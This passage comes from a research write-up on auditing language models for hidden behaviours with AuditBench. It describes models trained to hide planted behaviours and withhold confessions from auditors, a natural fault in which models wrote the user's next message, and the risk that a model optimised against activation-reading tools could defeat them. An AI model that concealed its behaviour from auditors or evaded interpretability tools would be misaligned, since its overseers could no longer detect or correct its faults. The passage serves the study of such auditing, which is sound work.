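Other differences make planted behaviour harder to find. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, while a natural fault may come with no such concealment. The researchers found a natural fault in their own models, some of which had learned from a mistake in the KTO data to continue past their answer and write the user's next message. An automated scan found this in 20.3% of the sampled audit transcripts without using activations. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

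The natural cases in the Opus 4.6 audit are encouraging, but they involve a different task from AuditBench. Investigators already knew that the model switched languages and wanted to know why, while an AuditBench agent has to discover that there is a problem. We also can't calculate a success rate for the Opus audit, because nobody knows how many problems it missed.

On the same 14 behaviours, the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending only on how the researchers had trained the models. Ordinary training is another method again, so its rate could be above or below that range. A summary may also stop describing a model accurately once the model has been optimised against it. Tests on the AuditBench models can't show how much this matters, because their extra training taught them to withhold confessions, not to defeat the tools that read their activations.
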